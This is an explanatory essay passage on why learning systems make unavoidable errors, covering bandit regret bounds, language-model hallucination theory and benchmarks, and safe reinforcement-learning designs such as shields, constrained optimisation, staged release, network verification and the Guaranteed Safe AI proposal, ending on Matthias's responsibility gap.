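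Prior knowledge can greatly reduce a learner's regret. According to *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013), a learner that knows the best success rate and the gap can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Knowing only the gap is not enough to guarantee this. Even a learner that knows the two rates are 0.5 and 0.6, but not which belongs to which arrangement, has a 50% chance of starting with the worse one.

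The bound also assumes that the rates never change, so it is too low for Matthias's office tower. After a million passengers, a learner that only just meets the bound tries the lobby about once in 20,000 passengers. If a conference made spreading the cars out work badly, the learner would soon notice. But if a change in traffic made the lobby the better choice while spreading the cars out worked as well as before, hundreds of thousands of passengers might pass before the learner had even 20 new trials of the lobby. An elevator that has to keep up with such changes must explore more often, and so make more errors, than Lai and Robbins's bound requires.

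### Eight rules, three mistakes

Errors can be unavoidable even when nothing is random. Suppose each of three floors is either always busy or always quiet on weekday mornings, which makes eight possible rules. The controller visits the floors one at a time and must predict whether each will be busy before it finds out.

The halving method predicts whatever most of the remaining rules imply. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the method discards them. One mistake leaves at most four of the eight rules, two mistakes leave at most two, and three mistakes leave one, which must be right. The method therefore makes at most three mistakes, however many mornings it runs. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules.

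No method can guarantee fewer than three mistakes here. An adversary could decide the truth as the game goes along, always answering the opposite of what the controller predicted. After three floors the controller has made three mistakes, and exactly one of the eight rules fits all the answers, so the adversary could have chosen that rule at the start and given the same answers. If someone fixes the truth in advance, a controller that tosses a coin for each floor makes 1.5 mistakes on average, and no method can guarantee a lower average.

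The number of rules matters less than how they are related. If exactly one of eight floors is busy, there are again eight possible rules, but a controller that predicts "quiet" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake identifies the busy floor.

A controller that is allowed to ask can avoid all errors by predicting only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise waiting to be told the answer. With three independent floors it asks three times, and with one busy floor among eight it may have to ask seven times. So only a learner that must predict before it knows the answer is forced to make mistakes. All these limits also depend on the true rule being one of the eight, and if it isn't, the learner may never stop making mistakes.

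### When an error cannot be undone

Bandit theory treats every error as a small loss that leaves the learner free to continue. Much of reinforcement learning similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any situation to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

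Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, forever. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour from wherever it has ended up. They call this property asymptotic optimality. They also assume that the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption.

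They proved that, under these conditions, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible, roughly, if the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will end up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues compare the second outcome to a psychiatric hospital that takes away pens, and call it incapacitation.

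The proof relies on the agent having to try every course of action again and again. Suppose it stopped trying one after 50 attempts. There is a possible environment, identical to the real one so far, in which the 51st attempt brings maximum rewards forever. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it can't ignore the possibility. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If a dangerous course of action remains available and destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%.

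As a child, one of the three wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent with the guarantee would have to settle the question.

An agent that weighs probabilities can decide not to explore. In another example from the same paper, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. Rewards are discounted by 10% per step. Trying B at the very start, and going back to A if it fails, is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for staying with A, so the experiment is worthwhile. If B fails at step 100, however, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It might therefore never discover that B has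 become the better action, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

No ordinary product is guaranteed to work in every computable environment, and an elevator controller that can only stop at a floor or pass it can't try everything, so the theorem doesn't predict how elevators will behave. But where damage can be permanent, the proof of eventual optimality that Matthias imagined a manufacturer offering can be worth very little, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do from inside the trap would work better. Cohen and colleagues suggest a more modest guarantee, that an agent which leaves exploration to a mentor will eventually perform at least as well as the mentor.

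### What is left when learning stops

Even a controller that knew the rates in the first building and always spread out the cars would fail 400,000 of a million passengers. A controller that had to learn the rates would fail about 68 more. Statisticians call the 400,000 failures irreducible error because choosing better between the two arrangements would not prevent them.

The same thing happens in prediction. Suppose that 70% of the students who did all the assignments, read nothing and watched every lecture earn a B. The grade network receives the same three inputs for all of these students, so it makes the same prediction for each and will be wrong about at least 30% of them. A fourth input, such as whether a student was ill during the exam, might reduce this error, so the error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

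A designer can still choose which errors to make. If 10 out of 100 identical-looking cell images show cancer, a network that reports cancer for all of them raises 90 false alarms, while one that reports none misses 10 cancers. Matthias says that the designers of the lung cancer network accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and that this was the best they could do. This trade-off describes the network's errors much better than "exploration" does.

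Learners also make errors because training examples never cover every case. Suppose a controller has seen every floor except two, and must predict whether each of those is busy. Both could be busy, neither could be, or only the first or only the second could be. Any pair of predictions is completely right in one of these four cases, half right in two, and completely wrong in one, so on average half the predictions are right. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives David Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs with yes or no.

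The no-free-lunch theorem's average gives every possible labelling the same probability. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this amounts to assuming that the training data provide no evidence about anything else. Almost all possible labellings look random, for the same reason that almost no long string has a short description. In real buildings, however, a floor that was busy on Monday is usually busy on Tuesday. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure that neural networks are well suited to. The theorem still shows that no learner is guaranteed to be accurate on unseen cases without assuming something about the world.

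That assumption can also stop being true. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters in use. Crites and Barto's elevator controllers encountered such a shift when passengers started going up as well as down. Unlike errors from noise, errors from shift can in principle be corrected by training on examples of the new situation, though the system may then forget some of what it learned about the old one.

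### Facts that appear once

Errors that remain after learning have been studied most in language models. These models sometimes make plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

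In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that some errors of this kind should occur even if every training document is true. They studied base models, the product of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would let a model work out. With a probability of at least 99%,

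hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The facts seen once count as a share of all n documents. The proof assumes at most one such fact per document, and that each statement missing from the training data is, on average, equally likely to be true.

Facts seen only once matter because they help estimate how often new facts will come up. Suppose a dataset has ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, four of Marie Curie's, and one each of two other people's. If you removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining nine would not include that birthday. So about 20% of future mentions should be of birthdays that are not in the data. This estimate comes from Alan Turing.

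A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. If 20% of future mentions are of new facts, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

The bound is useful only when false statements far outnumber facts. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the third term on the right is 300/364, or about 0.82. Subtracting 0.82 from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the bound gives no guarantee in this case.

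Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2025, which also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". They began by comparing a model that produces statements with one that only judges them. The judge sees a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Without questions, they proved that

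error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The judge can accept false statements or reject valid ones, and both errors imply false output from the model. The judge accepts a false statement when the model gives it a probability above the threshold, and adding up these probabilities shows that the model must produce false statements at least as often as the judge accepts them. When the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given each of them very little probability. But calibration requires the model to put about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does, so most of that probability goes to false statements. The 2 appears because each kind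 of statement makes up only half of the judge's test.

For arbitrary facts, again with a probability of at least 99%, the result is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and each question has at least the stated number of wrong answers. Suppose there are a billion training examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only example for that person. The right-hand side is then 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated model must answer wrongly at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. The questions have to come up as often as they do in the training data, so the bound doesn't apply to a user who asks only about celebrities.

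Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated learner can nearly match this lower bound. In the case with a billion examples, its error rate would be at most 20.0%.

Many other false statements can't be explained this way. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in its training data. Book and article titles usually appear many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing them, so something else must cause those errors.

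Some errors come from the model's design. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has the same input, "out of", whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More data wouldn't fix this, but using the whole sentence as input would. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted them correctly.

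Kalai and Vempala's framework also defines hallucination in an odd way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework has no standard of truth beyond what the source of the documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a correct theorem that was not in Wikipedia. This matters a lot for research, though hardly at all for facts like birthdays.

### Saying "I don't know"

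Even so, a finished product doesn't have to make false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates: it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it isn't calibrated, meaning that its outputs don't resemble the training text, in which people rarely admit ignorance. Real models also become less calibrated during post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterwards.

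Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to the way developers score models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer, but if it is 70% sure, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain.

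*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of what models can recall without searching the web, already penalises guessing. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores zero. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (November 2025) reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but that model also got 53% of the questions right, so it was wrong on about 41% of all questions.

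The published scores allow the same calculation for newer models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, original questions) | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the older model had the easier test. Between the two Gemini models, the share of right answers rose by only six points, while the share of wrong ones fell by 36 points. Most of the improvement comes from abstaining, as the theory would suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that got 54% right and abstained on the rest would get the same score, so the score alone need not be a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI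 model* (2026) took it to be. For somebody who would act on a wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon is considerably safer than Claude Fable 5.1, although it gets fewer questions right.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's overall gains to this. Yet Argon isn't among the top three for net score, which implies it gets no more than about half of the questions right. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

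Looking things up also helps, but it brings errors of its own. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an early 2026 test of longer conversations in which the best system, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, searching cut references to wrong or non-existent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

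The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google's search summaries were right 91% of the time in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google objected that the test questions were unrepresentative and sometimes wrong. Another AI model, which can also make mistakes, checked the answers. Still, some errors were plain misreadings. For example, Google's system found the right page about Yo-Yo Ma's membership of a hall of fame, then said there was no record of it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for mistakes like this, because a system could compare its answer with the page and withdraw the answer if the two conflict.

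### Which errors a maker has to permit

Logic alone makes very few errors unavoidable, although Matthias called them "unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system". A controller facing the eight rules can't guarantee fewer than three mistakes, and a network can't be right about both of two students who have identical inputs and different grades. A system that may ask or abstain can avoid even these mistakes. An elevator controller with people waiting has less freedom to do so than a chatbot, because leaving the cars where they are is also a choice and may be the wrong one.

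The Lai–Robbins bound is a theorem too, but it concerns averages. A lucky controller may settle on the better arrangement after a few trials, but no controller can do well in every building without using some trials to find out which building it is in. The language-model bounds are also statistical, and apply to calibrated models that answer rather than abstain. They don't rule out a useful model that makes very few false statements, and the latest scores suggest that developers can get closer to one by accepting more abstentions.

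Learning in the field is a choice, because the Lai–Robbins bound does not require the 680 trials to involve real passengers. However, the learner may have no other way to learn about something like the conference on floor 34.

Even then, the bound doesn't fully explain why Matthias's executive was stranded. It counts how often a learner must use a worse option, but doesn't require any option to be terrible. In the example, the options differ by one passenger in ten. An engineer could rule out every action that leaves somebody waiting more than five minutes when a car is available, and let the controller learn among the rest. The controller would still make errors, and the average wait might be slightly longer, but the manufacturer would have limited how bad a single error could be.

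## Designs that keep learning errors from doing harm

A limit on waiting times is one example of a more general reply to Matthias, which is that errors need not cause harm, even if the maker of a learning machine must permit them. An error is a choice that turns out worse than another one. Whether it harms anyone depends on where the machine makes it and which actions the machine could take, and designers have some control over both.

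### Learning in a simulator, then stopping

Crites and Barto's elevator controllers made their early mistakes on simulated passengers, and engineers can freeze a controller's weights before installing it. This works only if good choices in the simulator are also good choices in the building.

Suppose the simulated doors always close after three seconds, but real passengers often hold them for ten. The controller will plan too many stops, and because its weights are frozen, it will repeat the mistake every day. A controller that learned in the building would eventually correct it.

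Engineers can reduce this gap by varying the simulator, for instance by setting door times anywhere between two and fifteen seconds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists this method, called domain randomisation, among the ways to make testing more effective. It also partly answers Matthias's example of the conference on floor 34, because nobody has to foresee that conference if the simulator sends crowds to random floors at random times. A frozen controller that receives recent traffic as an input can then respond to a crowd without changing its weights, but randomisation doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to vary.

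### A shield that blocks dangerous actions

A learner can also explore in the real world behind a shield, a separate program that blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden outcome. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before learning starts, using a safety rule and a rough model of what each action could lead to. This doesn't require any knowledge of the learner's weights, so a shield works even if nobody can read the network.

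For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves around nine squares, in columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. C3 is an open elevator shaft, and column C slopes down towards it, so a robot on C1 or C2 may roll down one square whatever it tries to do. The rule is that the robot must never enter C3. To build the shield, a program works backwards from the shaft:

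| Round | Square ruled out | Reason | Move blocked from column B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C3 | It is the shaft | B3 to C3 |
| 1 | C2 | Any action there may end in C3 | B2 to C2 |
| 2 | C1 | Any action there may end in C2 | B1 to C1 |
| 3 | None | Every other square has a safe action | None |

The robot can explore columns A and B freely. From B1, it would have to roll twice to fall in, but the shield still blocks the move to C1 because no action there can rule out a fall.

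The same method handles rules about time. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a learner controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The tank could therefore gain 6 litres before the valve can close again, so the shield stops the learner from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

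A shield can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid the forbidden ones. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. Across the four kinds of task they tested, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster.

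A shield can block useful actions, because it rules out any action that could break the rule, however unlikely that is. If there is a parcel on C1, the robot will never fetch it, even if robots roll down the slope only once in a million visits. The rule also has to be achievable. If a thousand people leave floor 34 at once, no controller can pick them all up within five minutes, so no shield can enforce a rule that requires it.

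A more serious problem is that the model may be wrong. If somebody spills oil on B2, the robot could slide from there onto the slope, but the shield would still allow it to enter B2. The proof holds only if the surroundings behave in ways the model includes. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation. Still, identifying the dangerous squares takes much less knowledge than specifying what the robot should do on each of the others.

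### Limits on average cost

If nobody can write such a model, the learner can estimate the danger from experience. The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) defines as the problem of finding the behaviour with the highest expected reward for which

expected total cost ≤ limit,

where costs further in the future count for less. The cost could be the number of collisions, for example.

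A limit on an average allows individual cases to exceed it. A robot that has one collision in every 100 deliveries meets an average limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery. So does a robot that makes 9,999 deliveries without a collision and then has 100 collisions during the next one.

The learner may also exceed the limit while it is learning. Suppose a robot earns 10 points on a day when it drives fast and has one collision, and 6 points on a day when it drives slowly and has none. The limit is one collision in ten days. A common method subtracts a penalty from the score for each collision and adjusts the penalty every day. Suppose the penalty starts at 0 and rises each day by half the amount by which that day's collisions exceeded 0.1. A fast day then adds 0.45 to the penalty, and a slow day subtracts 0.05. The robot drives fast until the penalty is above 4, which takes nine days and causes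 nine collisions, when the limit would allow about one. After that it drives fast roughly one day in ten, as the limit permits.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning, and physical systems often need further safeguards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) instead keeps each update small and checks the harm it is estimated to cause. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), this bounds how badly one update can break the limit, but the learner has to estimate the harm from its new behaviour using data about its old behaviour. These methods are suitable when a violation would cause repairable damage, such as a dent, but are a poor choice when a single violation could kill somebody.

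### Exploring outwards from a safe starting point

Another approach is to start with something known to be safe and move outwards gradually. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt, an algorithm of this kind, to tune the controllers of small drones.

Suppose a drone's controller has one adjustable setting, and the drone is safe as long as its performance score is at least 4. Setting 5 is known to score 10, and the engineers assume that changing the setting by 1 changes the score by at most 2. Every setting from 2 to 8 must then be safe, because the score can fall by at most 6 over a distance of 3. The engineers test setting 8 and it scores 9, so every setting up to 10.5 must also be safe. If 10.5 scores only 5, the safe range grows only to 11, and it can hardly grow further if the scores keep falling.

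The engineers have explored far beyond their starting point without an unsafe flight. But setting 16 might be the best, and they will never find it if the settings around 13 are unsafe. As *GoSafe* (2021) explains, SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the best setting connected to the initial safe region. And if the score can change by 4 per unit instead of the assumed 2, setting 8 might have scored −2, and the drone could have crashed on the first test. SafeOpt uses a statistical model of the scores to judge which settings are safe, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

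In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a robot may enter a new place only if it can also return safely to the places it already knew. This guards against the traps that Cohen and colleagues studied. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to environments where the same action can have different results.

### Releasing a new version in stages

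A manufacturer can also limit how many people an error affects. It might install a new controller in one building, watch it for a month, then install it in ten buildings and later in a thousand. If something goes wrong, it can restore the old weights. This requires no model of elevators, but it works only if failures show up early, somebody notices them, and the first building resembles the others.

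Rare failures can easily go undetected in the early stages. If a controller fails seriously on one trip in 100,000, a first stage of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of revealing it. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 trips without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is rather generous, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing the test. They add that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the test result out of date.

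Restoring the old weights brings back the old controller but doesn't undo an injury. The weights also have to stay frozen between stages, or the early results won't apply to the later buildings.

### Proofs about small networks

The guarantees so far concern the learner's surroundings or its permitted actions. If a network is small enough and no longer being trained, engineers can also prove properties of the function it has learned. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights.

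Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current verifiers handle these and other networks. Each check concerns one property over a range of inputs, and is refuted if the verifier finds an exception. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner:

| Network's task | Weights | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
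|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. The 47 refuted checks are also useful because each one identifies, without a test flight, an input on which a network breaks a rule.

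A network's number of weights is a poor guide to what can be proved about it. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but its checks concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. By contrast, the competition's winning verifier left 77 of a tiny transformer's 200 checks unresolved. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten results elsewhere in the competition.

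A proof can also cover the wrong inputs. For the sentence classifiers, other software first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all their numbers, and checked whether the network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. A point in the box where the network gives the wrong answer might not correspond to any sentence anyone could write, and a paraphrase the researchers didn't think of might fall outside the box.

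The competition also included 80 properties to check for a controller that has to keep a small drone stable. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and refuted 12. But the proofs are about a simulated drone, whose movements are computed by a second neural network trained to approximate the real physics. If that network is inaccurate, a proof of stability may not hold for a real drone.

The verifiers themselves contain bugs. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding matters when an output is very close to a limit. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties, although its developers used Claude to write it in two months. AI may therefore make good verifiers much cheaper to build.

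Training a network to be provably robust can greatly reduce its accuracy. The competition included networks trained to give the same answer when every pixel of a photograph changes slightly. One design, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, classified 83.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. When the design was trained for changes of up to 8 steps, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

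### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for important decisions, engineers should build models that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds a few points for each risk factor. She says that adding explanations to an unreadable model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and argues that most people don't try to build a readable alternative.

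The assumption is that a readable model can be about as accurate as an unreadable one. This is plausible when each input has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, and anyone can check it by training both kinds of model on the same data. It is less plausible for Matthias's lung cancer network, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. For language, the main drawback of Gao and colleagues' sparse models is extra computation, not lost accuracy, but hardly anybody could get enough computing power to train one at the scale of the largest models.

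If a readable model is less accurate, the lost accuracy can matter more than the readability. A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes among 100,000 patients. Readability makes up for this only if it helps doctors catch at least that many mistakes, or more serious ones. The case for trying a readable model first is still strong, because it takes little effort to find out whether it is less accurate.

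A readable model can still be wrong. A doctor can see that a rule adds two points for smoking and object if that seems too low, but the right number depends on the patients.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend mathematical guarantees to much more capable AI. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The system itself can remain unreadable. If this worked, people could have the guarantee Matthias thought they would lack, even if he is right that nobody can read a network's knowledge.

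The designs described earlier fit the same scheme, although most of them offer weaker guarantees:

| Design | Model of the world | Specification | Example of an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, then freezing | The simulator | The reward | Passengers hold the doors open |
| Shield | Possible results of each action | The safety rule | The robot slides on oil |
| Limit on average cost | Past experience | The cost and its limit | Many collisions in one delivery |
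| Safe expansion | How fast the score can change | The lowest safe score | The score drops too quickly |
| Staged release | The first buildings | The failures that staff look for | A fault that takes years to appear |
| Verified network | The range of inputs | The permitted outputs | A sensor reports the wrong distance |

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of a wrong model. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

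(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. To guarantee 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300 million steps without an error. So even with a proof, somebody still has to test the world model by experiment.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since people now have to be convinced that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, counts this talk among the two most substantive critiques.

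Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage because people can criticise explicit assumptions. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. A dangerous plan needs an accurate model of only the part of the world it uses, whereas the guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the system might try.

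People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. If the range is too wide, the system may be unable to do anything useful, like the robot that can't fetch the parcel. If it is too narrow, somebody will do something that isn't on the list. The specification is difficult to write for a similar reason. Nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice, although "don't overflow" is easy to define for a water tank.

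One proposal for self-driving cars includes a monitor that checks during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions takes over. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because it allows for the model being wrong, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem in time.

### Progress since 2024

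Most of the money for this idea has come from ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, led by Dalrymple, to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular application such as balancing an electricity grid. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and one of its projects concerned learning systems that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. The researchers said a lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from adopting such systems.

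In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for this work. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA started a related programme in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes it as an attempt to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning.

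ARIA's expectation about AI and proofs looks sound. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove several security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The agents found no new flaws in the parts they verified. Given older versions with known flaws, they identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. The project did not cover the whole app, and people still gave input and reviewed the work at key stages.

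Proofs are therefore becoming easier to produce, but this helps most where the world model is easy to write. Code and computer chips already have exact descriptions because people designed them. An electricity grid is harder to describe because it also includes millions of customers who decide when to charge their cars. A faster verifier doesn't make it easier to write a model of their behaviour.

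## Who permits the errors and who answers for them

Some harmful errors will get past all of these designs, and somebody may have to answer for them. Matthias thought that if the machine learned the behaviour that caused the harm, it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He called this the responsibility gap.

### How the gap opens

Matthias starts with ordinary products, whose manuals describe how they will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. A candle's manual is unwritten, but everyone knows it. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

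No manual can list everything a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around an apartment and injures a child. Neither Sony nor the parents knew it would start to gallop.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, set out the argument in steps, which are roughly these:

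1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do in normal use.
2. Without such predictions, none of them fully controls it.
3. People are responsible only for what they control.
4. So none of them is responsible for the harm it does.

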